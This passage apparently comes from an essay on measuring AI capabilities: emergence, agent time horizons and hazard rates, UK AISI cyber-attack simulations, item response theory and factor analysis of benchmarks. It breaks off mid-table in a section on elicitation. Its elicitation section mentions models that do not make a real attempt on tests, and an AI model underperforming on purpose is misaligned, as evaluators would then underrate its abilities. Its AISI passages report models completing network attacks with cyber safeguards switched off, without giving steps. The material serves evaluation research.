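Later replies tested the idea on other data. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), plotted results against pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text. They scored MMLU and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese, by accuracy and by two continuous measures based on the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. On all three measures, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared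 models that were trained on addition and differed only in their random seed. The models fell into two clusters even on a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, so a hard cut-off in the scoring can't have created the division. Averaging over seeds would have hidden the two clusters, just as averaging over runs hides the all-or-nothing model.

According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Lu and colleagues doubted emergence for a different reason, attributing the supposed new abilities to memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt.

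The replies refute the claim that every jump comes from all-or-nothing scoring, but they don't show that the component capabilities jumped. If a multiple-choice question requires five skills and each improves from 60% to 90%, the chance of having all five rises from 8% to 59%. The probability of the right answer will rise with it, even when measured on a continuous scale, because such a scale removes the scoring threshold but the question still requires all five skills.

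### A half-life for AI agents

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the product rule to METR's time-horizon data. Imagine a task as a series of minutes, measured by the time a human would need, and suppose that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in each minute if it has not failed already. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. If the agent gets through one minute with probability q, it gets through t minutes with probability q^t, which one can also write as

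S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where S is the success rate and h is the 50% time horizon. The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's together. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, and it makes no difference whether one thinks of an hour's work as six steps or sixty.

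The exponential-decay model has one free parameter, so one measured horizon is enough to calculate all the others. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord judged by eye that exponential decay fitted the agents' results about as well as METR's logistic curve, which has two parameters. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents of the time were bad at recovering from mistakes.

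A web version, also titled *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), adds the claim that cutting the hazard by the same factor throughout a task lengthens every horizon by that factor, whatever the shape of the curve. This is true only if the hazard is constant. If the hazard falls as a task goes on, halving it more than doubles every horizon, because the added minutes are less risky than the earlier ones. METR had found that the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days, which under a constant hazard means the hazard was halving about every seven months.

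Human success rates didn't fit the constant-hazard model. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord's essay gives the model's prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but that figure comes from halving the success rate each time the task length doubles, and the model requires squaring it. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction should be about 0.4%, and people departed from the model even further than Ord thought.

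In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, the usual next step beyond exponential decay in the statistics of survival:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

This has the same form as a detector's miss rate in Quick pooling. The scale s sets how long the tasks can be. The shape k sets how the hazard changes, since the hazard is proportional to t^(k−1). It falls if k is below 1, stays constant if k = 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found a k of about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models. The table shows what these shapes imply for agents with the same 50% horizon.

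| Task length | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Eight times the 50% horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

A lower k isn't simply better or worse. It means more success on very long tasks and less on short ones.

Hamilton found k below 1 for every model and concluded that AI agents "get better over time" within a task. Ord was persuaded by that consistency and revised his view in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He estimated k at about 0.6 for most AI models, with little change as models improved. Claude Opus 4.5 had a long 50% horizon but an unremarkable 80% horizon. A k closer to the human value would have explained this, but the model's estimated k was much like that of other models, which puzzled Ord.

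The Weibull curve fits no better than METR's logistic curve. Hamilton's comparison favoured each curve for seven models, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. The curves agree closely for success rates between 20% and 80%, where most of the information is, but diverge outside that range. According to Ord, the 99% horizon, the length of task a model completes 99% of the time, is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic. Ord leans slightly towards the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain. Hamilton estimates that settling the question directly would take more than 10,000 easy tasks.

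### Why the pooled hazard falls

Whichever curve is right, it describes many tasks pooled together, while the claim that agents become less likely to fail as a task proceeds is about single tasks. Suppose an agent's hazard is constant within each task, with a half-life of 10 minutes on the hard half of the tasks and 1,000 minutes on the easy half. The agent fails 25% of its attempts when the tasks are 10 minutes long. Lengthening them from 100 minutes to 110 loses fewer than 1% of the remaining successes, because the agent has already failed almost all the hard tasks by then. The pooled hazard falls steeply only because nearly all the remaining successes are on easy tasks.

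METR's own curve can arise in this way. Let each task have a constant hazard r, so that the agent's success rate on it is e^(−rt), and let r vary across tasks with an exponential distribution of mean 1/h. This distribution has density h e^(−hr), so most tasks have a low hazard and a few have a high one. The pooled success rate is the average of e^(−rt) over tasks:

S(t) = ∫ h e^(−hr) e^(−rt) dr = h/(h + t) = 1/(1 + t/h)

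with the integral running from zero to infinity. Dividing top and bottom by t/h and taking logarithms turns this into σ(log h − log t), which is METR's logistic formula with a slope β of 1. The pooled hazard is the rate at which log S falls, or 1/(h + t). It starts at 1/h and has halved by the time the task length reaches h, even though every individual hazard is constant.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length for its original tasks, close to the ln 2, or 0.69, that corresponds to a β of 1. A slope below 0.69 doesn't rule out constant hazards. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that every logistic curve of this kind with a β of 1 or less, and every Weibull curve with a k of 1 or less, is an average of constant-hazard curves for some spread of hazards across tasks. In one of Zhao's simulations,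 every task had a constant hazard, but a Weibull curve fitted to the pooled results had a k of 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that Ord took as evidence of falling hazards.

Rising hazards can produce the same curves. Zhao proves that a logistic curve with slope β is compatible with any within-task shape of β or more, if difficulty varies across tasks in the right way. A pooled β of 0.8 could therefore come from tasks on which the agent's hazard falls slightly, stays constant or rises steeply, as it might if early mistakes led to later ones. Testing more tasks would give a more precise estimate of the curve but would not narrow this range.

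In a footnote to his 2025 essay, Ord warns that if some tasks are easier per minute than others, a pooled curve will suggest a falling hazard even when every task has a constant one. The title of his 2026 post goes further than its evidence allows. Hamilton's result still helps predict how often an agent will succeed on a new task drawn from the same mixture. But it gives no reason to think that an agent halfway through a job has become less likely to fail, which a supervisor would need to know to decide when to check its work.

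### Separating the two explanations

Repeated runs of the same task provide information that the pooled curve lacks. If a task has a constant hazard r, two independent runs of length t both succeed with probability e^(−rt) × e^(−rt) = e^(−2rt), which is also the success rate for one run of length 2t. This equality holds for every r, so it also holds for the average over tasks with any mix of hazards. Under constant hazards, the rate at which two runs of length t both succeed should therefore match the ordinary success curve at length 2t.

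If the within-task shape is k, the factor is 2^(1/k) instead of 2. It is more than 2 when the hazard falls over the task (k < 1) and less than 2 when the hazard rises (k > 1). As k grows, the factor approaches 1, because the agent comes to either always or never solve a given task, and two runs then both succeed as often as one does. At the 50% horizon of the curve 1/(1 + t/h), two runs both succeed 33% of the time if hazards are constant and 41% if k = 2.

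Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs. For GPT-5 in METR's original set of tasks, the factor was 1.23, with a 95% interval from 1.09 to 1.45, far below the 2 expected under constant hazards. This estimate used only pairs of runs launched at different times, to reduce the risk that a shared technical fault had given them the same result. The same analysis gave intervals entirely below 2 for all five leading models in the original set. A falling hazard would require an interval entirely above 2, and no model had one in any of the analyses that Zhao counts as formal evidence. Zhao also cites a study by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. Under constant hazards, it would be four times shorter.

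The evidence against falling hazards is weaker than these figures suggest. On METR's enlarged set of tasks, only five leading models had enough runs at different times, and three of them had intervals below 2. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only tasks that METR had timed people on, the test did not rule out a constant hazard for any of ten leading models. The method also assumes that difficulty per minute varies in the same way among short tasks as among long ones, and that nothing else made repeated runs agree. Neither assumption can be tested with METR's data. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and code and says that the results were personally checked. The doubling rule can be verified using just the two lines above.

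Even if the factor is below 2, two explanations are possible. The agent's hazard might rise during a task because errors compound. Or a task that takes a person twice as long might be more than twice as hard for the AI, even if nothing builds up during the attempt. Nguyen and Fithian have shown that difficulty for AIs doesn't rise in proportion to human time, at least on short tasks. Each of METR's tasks has only one length, so repeating the runs can't distinguish between these explanations.

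Testing the same task at several lengths would distinguish these possibilities. An evaluator could cut a ten-hour job off after one hour, two hours and five hours, score each shortened version, and run every version many times. The success rates would show how the hazard, or the chance of failing at each point after succeeding so far, changes within that job. Zhao also suggests planting an error partway through some runs. If the agent then does worse than on runs without the planted error, its own mistakes make later failure more likely, and if it returns to normal, it can recover.

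### Thirty-two steps through a network

Evaluators can also learn about individual steps by recording how far each attempt gets. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this with The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company's network. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The steps form a sequence, so a model that can't get past one of them never reaches the later ones.

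Before April 2026, no model had finished the task, so every model's completion rate was zero. But AISI compared seven models on a fixed budget of 10 million tokens and found that the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The best single run reached step 22.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* then reported the first completions, on a budget of 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps and never finished. The ability seems to appear between one model and the next if only completions are counted, but the average number of steps had already been rising for a year and a half, and Mythos Preview continued that rise.

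Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the completion rate. The exact 95% interval runs from 7% to 65%. If the true rate were below 7%, three or more successes would be very unlikely, and if it were above 65%, three or fewer would be. If Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 had been equally able, all three successes in their twenty combined attempts would have been Mythos Preview's about one time in ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts a month later. The interval for that result is 26% to 88%, which overlaps widely with the earlier version's. For GPT-5.5, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported 2 completions in 10 attempts, and AISI's later post reported 3. With so few attempts, a difference of one completion is not meaningful.

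The average number of steps completed is more precise but still ambiguous, because a model that always stops after step 16 has the same average as one that completes all 32 steps half the time and none otherwise. Considering the average and the completion rate together narrows the possibilities. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% completion rate would imply a 96.3% success rate per step, and failed attempts would stop after about 12 steps on average. Mythos Preview's three completions account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18. This suggests that it had more difficulty with the later steps. Seven attempts are weak evidence, though, and some may have run out of tokens, since models got further with larger budgets.

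A failed attempt shows nothing about the steps after the one that stopped it. AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, involves an attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it because it got stuck on the ordinary computer network that came earlier. AISI pointed out that this result didn't show the model was weak at attacking industrial systems. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

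By December 2026, AISI had a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models, with their safeguards against cyber misuse switched off, succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* gives GPT-6.2 Astra's record as 12 successes in 12 attempts. That puts a 95% lower bound of 78% on its success rate, and the same bound would apply to every step the task requires. But AISI planted no route through Zero Energy, and the models found their own. If a network has several routes, a model can fail at a step on one and still finish by another, so even a perfect record doesn't show that it can do any particular step.

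## Can separate capabilities be recovered from scores?

Results on a varied set of tasks provide more evidence about a model's separate capabilities than the record of one long task. If a model fails most tasks that need web research and passes most that don't, the natural explanation is that it is weak at web research. Psychologists have long inferred mental abilities from patterns like this in people's test answers, and researchers now apply the same methods to AI models.

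### What the pattern of passes adds

Item response theory, in the simple version used so far, gives each task one number, its difficulty b_i. The two-parameter version also gives it a discrimination a_i, which measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones:

P(pass task i) = σ(a_i (θ − b_i))

A model whose ability θ exceeds a task's difficulty by one logit has an 88% chance of passing if the task's discrimination is 2, but a 62% chance if it is 0.5. A confusing question or a faulty answer key can lower discrimination.

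If the analyst already knows the tasks' parameters, the best estimate of θ is the value that makes the observed results most probable. Let r_i be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The logarithm of the probability of all the results is then

Σ r_i a_i (θ − b_i) − Σ log(1 + e^(a_i (θ − b_i)))

The results appear only in the first sum, where θ is multiplied by Σ a_i r_i. The estimate therefore depends on the number of passes, with each pass weighted by its task's discrimination. Suppose a test has four tasks of difficulty 0, two with a discrimination of 2 and two with a discrimination of 0.5. A model that passes only the two high-discrimination tasks has an estimated ability of 0.86, and a model that passes only the other two has an estimated ability of −0.86, although both score 50%.

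When all the discriminations are equal, the total score contains all the information the results give about θ. The pattern of passes and failures still tests the assumption that a single ability explains the results. For two tasks, the chance of passing only the easier one, divided by the chance of passing only the harder one, is e^(b_hard − b_easy), whatever the model's ability. If the difficulties are four logits apart, passing only the easier task should be about 55 times as common as passing only the harder one. If some models regularly pass only the harder task, the two tasks must draw on different abilities.

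### Strengths that offset weaknesses

With several abilities, the analyst also needs a rule for combining them. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, use a compensatory rule, which adds them up. For two abilities it amounts to

P = σ(k1 θ1 + k2 θ2 − d)

where k1 and k2 are the weights of the abilities on that task, and d reflects the task's difficulty. A conjunctive rule requires both abilities, so the probabilities multiply:

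P = σ(θ1 − b1) × σ(θ2 − b2)

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) gives recognising a person as an example of a compensatory task, since a clear voice can make up for a blurred face. Finding a fact online and then using it in a program is closer to a conjunctive task. The table compares the two rules for six imaginary models, with both weights set to 0.7, d to 1.5, and b1 and b2 to 0.

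| First ability | Second ability | Compensatory | Conjunctive |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | 1% | 1% |
| 0 | 0 | 18% | 25% |
| 2 | 2 | 79% | 78% |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 96% |
| 4 | −2 | 48% | 12% |
| 6 | −2 | 79% | 12% |

For the four balanced models, the rules give nearly the same results. The largest gap is 7 points, which would take a few hundred attempts to detect, and refitting the weights would shrink it. The rules give clearly different results for the two lopsided models. To tell which rule is right, an analyst therefore needs models that are much better at one ability than another. The analyst also needs tasks that measure each ability alone, to identify those models.

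### The case for a few numbers

Most strong models seem to be strong at nearly everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, reviews three attempts to find the abilities behind benchmark scores. Two used factor analysis, which explains the correlations between many scores by a smaller number of hidden quantities called factors. The third used principal component analysis, a related method that finds the few weighted sums of the scores that account for most of their variation.

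| Study | Models | Average correlation between tests | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 0.56 | Three factors, labelled language modelling, reasoning and comprehension |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 0.73 | A general factor accounting for 66% of the variance, plus one narrower factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | not given | Three components accounting for 97% of the variance, the first for about 80% |

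Ruan and colleagues also used their components to predict, from the results of weaker models, how stronger models would do on complex tasks outside the original benchmarks, including some that earlier researchers had called emergent. These predictions were more accurate than those based on the models' size or training compute.

The most impressive evidence comes from Krumdick and colleagues, who ran 65 models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They fitted a compensatory statistical model, with one general ability and several narrower ones, to the results of 55 models and tested it on the other ten. Using a new model's answers to just 16 well-chosen questions, they predicted its scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. With 128 questions, the error was below 6 points. By favouring questions with short texts and answers, they reduced the number of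 tokens needed to get the error below 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000.

If sixteen answers can predict 112 scores, those scores can't be measuring 112 unrelated things. However, the tasks were new only to the ten models. The other 55 had already answered all the questions, and the method used their answers to work out how difficult each question was and which abilities it required. The main analysis also left out reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, although a preliminary check suggested that the results apply to them too.

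Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) goes further and gives each model a single number. It applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks, so a model with capability C has an expected score of σ(a_b (C − D_b)) on a benchmark with difficulty D_b and discrimination a_b. Epoch can compare the difficulties of two benchmarks using models tested on both. A chain of these comparisons lets it compare an old model with a new one even if they share no benchmark. This is a sensible use of highly correlated scores for ranking models or tracking general progress.

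### What a shared factor might be

Scores on two tests can correlate across models even if the tests share no underlying ability. Suppose a model's ability to fix bugs and its ability to do web research each equal its size, on some suitable scale, plus an independent random amount. If size has a variance of 3 across models and each random amount has a variance of 1, the two abilities have a correlation of 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. Factor analysis would find a strong general factor, but among models of the same size, skill at one task would not predict skill at the other. Damaging a model's ability to fix bugs would leave its web research intact.

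Model size seems to be part of the explanation. Kearns reports that Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training). He argues that such factors are largely stand-ins for size. That goes too far for Ilić and Gignac's general factor, since the number of parameters explained only 25% of its variance. But models of equal size can differ in the amount and quality of their training data, and those differences would also raise or lower many scores together.

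The result also depends on which models the analyst includes. In the example above, restricting the sample to models of similar size reduces the variance of size from 3 to 1/3 and the correlation from 0.75 to 0.25, so the general factor shrinks although no model has changed. Zhou and colleagues think different samples are the most likely reason why Burnell's group found three factors and Ilić and Gignac, only months later, found one dominant factor. Burnell's three factors also fitted poorly by the usual standards, which the group expected with only 29 models. Ilić and Gignac had more than 3,800 models available but removed most of them as redundant. Krumdick and colleagues note that most models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which they used, are adaptations of a few base models. Such closely related models provide much less evidence about how abilities vary than the same number of independently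 trained models would.

The choice of tests matters in the same way. Zhou and colleagues point out that two tests correlate only if their questions are hard for some models and easy for others. A test that every model passes does not correlate with anything, so the ability it measures does not show up in the analysis.

Even with an ideal sample, the factors are partly a matter of choice. Suppose one set of tasks depends only on ability x and another only on ability y. An analyst could instead describe each model by a general ability, g = (x + y)/2, and a leaning, h = (x − y)/2. Since x = g + h and y = g − h, both descriptions predict the same passes and failures, so no amount of such data could show whether a model really has two separate abilities or one general ability and a leaning. The usual factor-analysis software selects one description by a convention, such as that each test should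 depend mainly on one factor.

The scale is also partly arbitrary. In the one-parameter model, replacing θ with A = e^θ and b with D = e^b turns σ(θ − b) into A/(A + D), and the predictions stay the same. If an AI's ability rises from θ = 0 to 1 and then to 2, the two gains are equal. On the A scale, it rises from 1 to 2.7 and then to 7.4, so the second gain is almost three times as large as the first. Whether a chart of AI ability over time shows steady or accelerating progress can therefore depend on the scale. A good argument for the θ scale is that each extra unit multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. This gives the unit a clear meaning for predicting passes, but it doesn't make each unit an equal amount of ability in any other sense. ECI has the same problem, and Epoch sets its zero and unit by convention.

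### Separating size from ability

Kearns's own proposal, the structured capabilities model, tries to remove the confusion between size and ability. Ordinary factor analysis writes a model's benchmark scores as

x = Lf + e

where f is a list of abilities, L contains the weight of each ability on each benchmark, and e is measurement error. Size has no place in this formula, so if size affects every score, it can show up as a general ability. The method of Ruan and colleagues does include training compute, but its abilities are weighted sums of the observed scores with no separate error term. A benchmark's quirks and faulty questions then become part of the supposed abilities.

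The structured capabilities model combines the two. Size influences the abilities, and the abilities determine the scores, apart from an error specific to each benchmark. Kearns fitted all three models to Open LLM Leaderboard results on the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language problems. He reports that his model fitted better than ordinary factor analysis on measures that penalise complexity, and that the dominant factor resembling size disappeared. The structured model also predicted scores on subtasks left out of the fit more accurately than Ruan and colleagues' method.

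This improves on treating size as an ability, and the held-out predictions support it more strongly than the fit does. But the method requires each model's size, which most companies no longer publish for their leading models. It also accounts for only one shared cause. If a developer improves its training data and all its models get better at both logic and geography, the two will still look related after the adjustment for size. Since the evidence comes from one leaderboard and one family of problems, other data might yield different abilities.

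### Rating what each task demands

Another approach, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), assesses a model without comparing it with others. It rates how much of each ability a question requires, then finds the level at which the model starts to fail. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in an early version of a paper later published in *Nature*.

They wrote scoring guides for 18 kinds of demand. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two are how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. Each demand gets a level from 0 to 5 or more. The levels are meant to reflect human success rates. A group of 10^L people should have a better than 95% chance of including someone who can answer a question of level L. By the rule of three, that means a success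 rate of about 3% at level 2 and 0.03% at level 4. A nineteenth rating measures how hard the answer is to guess.

GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the ratings five people agreed on. The ratings showed that many benchmarks don't isolate the ability they are meant to test. For example, a set of civil service exam questions presented as a test of logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other abilities.

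To measure a model's scientific knowledge, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions in which no other demand has a higher level than the knowledge demand. They plot the model's pass rate at each level of knowledge demand and fit a logistic curve. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it passes half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, passed 62% of the 3,785 questions selected for natural science and had an ability of 4.3. If an evaluator repeated each level 5 question 500 times, the overall pass rate would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3 because the pass rate at each level wouldn't change.

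This keeps the score from changing with the proportion of hard questions, but it doesn't fully isolate an ability. A model with unlimited scientific knowledge might still fail at level 4 logical reasoning. If the level 4 science questions also require level 4 logic, the model will fail them and appear to have a knowledge ability of about 4. The 4.3 threshold therefore still combines abilities, though much less than a benchmark score does. According to the supplement to the *Nature* version, the results depend on how demands occur together in the collection.

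The main test of ADeLe was whether the ratings could predict which questions a model would pass. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical predictor on the 19 ratings and the model's results. They scored each predictor by how often it gave a randomly chosen pass a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages weighted towards the stronger models. The rival method trained a language model to predict success from the question's text.

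| Questions to predict | ADeLe ratings | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings do better where prediction is harder, and training took four seconds per model instead of 300 hours. On new benchmarks, the predicted probabilities differed from the actual pass rates by about 4 percentage points on average. The predictions were less accurate for reasoning models. On new benchmarks, they scored 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, describes the method as about 88% accurate on new tasks. That figure seems to come from GPT-4o's 0.88 on familiar tasks, and it doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions were correct.

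These results support the ratings more than the ability profiles, because the predictor uses the demands of each question and does not use the model's 18 abilities. Zhou and colleagues also tried predicting from the profile by converting the gap between each ability and each demand into a probability and averaging the results. The best version scored 0.76, although it used familiar questions. Its probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points on average, compared with 1 point for the trained predictor.

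The same experiment also compares compensatory and conjunctive rules. An ordinary average, which lets high values make up for low ones, scored 0.741. A geometric average, which a single very low value pulls down sharply, scored 0.738. A mixture of the two gave the 0.76. Neither rule did clearly better, even with 16,108 rated questions, but the comparison is rough because most of the 18 terms concern abilities that a given question hardly needs.

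Good prediction also doesn't show that there are 18 separate abilities. Predictions from only six of the ratings scored 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on new benchmarks, almost as good as predictions from all 19. Predictions from just three ratings, for how unusual, long and guessable a question is, scored 0.74 on familiar tasks, and none of those three properties is an ability. Zhou and colleagues respond that the most useful ratings differ between model families, so a short list chosen for today's models might fail for later ones.

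Other limits come from the questions. All of them are text, very few reach level 5, and only about 300 are used to measure how well a model understands other minds. Some strong models have estimated abilities above 5, which are extrapolated from the fitted curve beyond the range of the questions. The models tested are also old now. Zhou and colleagues plan to split the top level into finer ones, which newer models make more urgent.

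### Searching for the halfway point

The shortage of hard questions is a general problem. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of two models that scored 91.3% and 90.4% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but were more than 20 points apart on a harder successor.

Item response theory shows which questions are worth asking. In the two-parameter model, a question that a model passes with probability p contributes

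information = a² p (1 − p)

and the standard error of the estimated ability is at least one divided by the square root of the total information. The contribution is largest at p = 50%. With a discrimination of 1, a hundred questions that the model passes half the time locate its ability to within a standard error of 0.2 logits. If it passed 95% of the questions, the same precision would take about 530.

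Adaptive tests use this by choosing each question based on the answers so far. Wang and colleagues add a way to create suitable questions when none exist. They first built a bank of questions in each of four areas, including following detailed instructions and resisting pressure to agree with a user's mistake. Nine reference models attempted each question 40 times, and a question stayed in the bank if at least one of them passed it between 20% and 80% of the time. They then used a one-parameter statistical model to estimate each question's difficulty from the results, separately for each area.

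A new model starts with questions from this bank. If they are too easy or too hard for it, a search program writes new ones by taking a simple request and adding complications, such as a limit on length or a persuasive objection from the user. The program tries each new question on the model and gives the question a score of 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the model's pass rate on it. The score is highest when the model passes half the time. The program then favours the requests and complications that have scored well. Finally, the nine reference models attempt the new questions, and their results place the questions on the existing scale.

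That last step becomes unreliable for a model far ahead of the reference group. Suppose the new model passes a question half the time, and its ability is four logits above that of the best reference model. That reference model has a 1.8% chance of passing, so it will fail all 40 attempts nearly half the time. If the others fail too, we can tell that the question is hard but not how hard it is. Stronger reference models would help, but someone would need to keep adding them.

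Adaptive testing efficiently measures a model's position on a scale, but it doesn't reveal which abilities the scale combines. Wang and colleagues model each area with a single ability, so the order of its questions by difficulty should be the same for all models. If one model struggles with length limits and another with required keywords, a single score for each model doesn't show that difference. Krumdick and colleagues allow for several abilities, but they choose the questions that best predict scores across many tasks, and they expect this to favour questions about general ability. The 16 questions that best predict an average could be a poor choice for finding one specific weakness.

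### Taking tasks apart

All these methods infer abilities from results on whole tasks. An evaluator can also change the task and see how one model's results change, as Jones proposed for people who combine sights and sounds. This avoids the problem of correlations across models because it compares the model only with itself.

The most obvious experiment is to test each part alone. If a model does web research correctly 80% of the time and writes the program correctly 25% of the time, the product rule predicts 20% on the combined task. A lower result would suggest that the model has trouble connecting the parts, such as planning or remembering what it found. Separate testing removes that difficulty because each test specifies which part to do.

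A second experiment supplies the answer to one step. If the step is necessary, the chance of completing the task is

P(task) = P(step) × P(rest, given the step)

and supplying the answer removes the first factor. If success on a task rises from 20% to 25% when the model receives the research it needs, it was getting that step right 20/25, or 80%, of the time. The calculation assumes that the model can use a supplied answer as well as one it found itself.

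Success rates with and without help also have to be compared separately for each task. Suppose a model always does the research on the easy half of the tasks and then finishes 40% of them, but can neither do the research nor finish the task on the hard half. Its overall success rate is 20%, with or without help on the research. The pooled rates would imply that it never fails at research, though it fails at research on half the tasks.

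Cybench (2024), a benchmark by Zhang, Perry and colleagues, contains 40 problems from hacking competitions. Each problem is divided into smaller questions that lead towards the solution, and AI agents tried the problems with and without this guidance.

| Model | Problems solved without guidance | Problems solved with guidance | Smaller questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15% | 43.9% |
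| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| o1-preview | 10% | 10% | 46.8% |

The first two columns differ by only one or two problems out of 40, so there is no clear sign that guidance helped these three models finish. They could do many of the parts, but probably not the ones that kept them from solving the whole problem. The model that did best on the parts, o1-preview, solved the fewest whole problems without guidance, so someone who saw only the first column would have ranked its component capabilities last.

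Leading models now solve most of the Cybench problems unaided, so guidance can't help them much. Longer simulations would now suit such experiments better. For example, the first version of Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network of AISI's Cooling Tower simulation. Starting some runs beyond that network would have directly tested the model's ability to attack industrial equipment.

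Removing a tool can show whether a model depends on it, but removing tools one at a time can be misleading. The table gives invented pass rates for an agent that can search the web and run code.

| How the agent succeeds | Both tools | No search | No code | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either tool is enough | 80% | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| It needs both | 80% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| It needs only search | 80% | 5% | 80% | 5% |
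| It needs neither | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The evaluator can tell the first and last agents apart only by removing both tools. Mulligan and Shaw's test of sight and hearing needed all four combinations for the same reason.

The last experiment varies one demand while holding the others constant. An evaluator might add irrelevant pages to a document to make the reading harder without changing the reasoning, or ask for ten simple sums instead of one to make a question longer without making the arithmetic harder. Wang and colleagues' method could also do this by adding one complication at a time to the same request.

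Varying a task's demands can also distinguish compensatory from conjunctive tasks without a collection of lopsided models. One model in the earlier table has abilities of 4 and −2. Making the task two logits easier for its strong ability has the same effect as raising that ability from 4 to 6. Under the compensatory rule, the model's pass rate rises from 48% to 79%. Under the conjunctive rule, it stays at 12%, and only making the task easier for the weak ability would help. However, it is hard to change one demand without affecting another. For example, a shorter document is easier to read but may leave out a hint the model was using.

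## How does elicitation change what a test shows?

Making a task easier in one respect can show which part of it a model fails at. An evaluator can also keep the task the same and improve the conditions, with better prompts, more tools, more compute or fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's performance on a test and its performance under better conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, concludes that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

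A model can fail because it lacks a component capability, because something in the set-up gets in its way, or because it doesn't make a real attempt. Their effects on the pass rate multiply. Suppose a model makes a real attempt on half its runs, the software lets 40% of those attempts reach the end, and the model succeeds on 90% of the ones that do. Its pass rate is 18%. Getting it to try every time would raise the rate to 36%, fixing the software would raise it to 45%, and doing both would raise it to 90%. An evaluator who tested the two improvements separately and added the gains would predict only 63%.

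### What each lever changes

The same lever can work in different ways, depending on how the evaluator uses it.

| Lever | Supplies a missing component | Removes an obstacle | Changes willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
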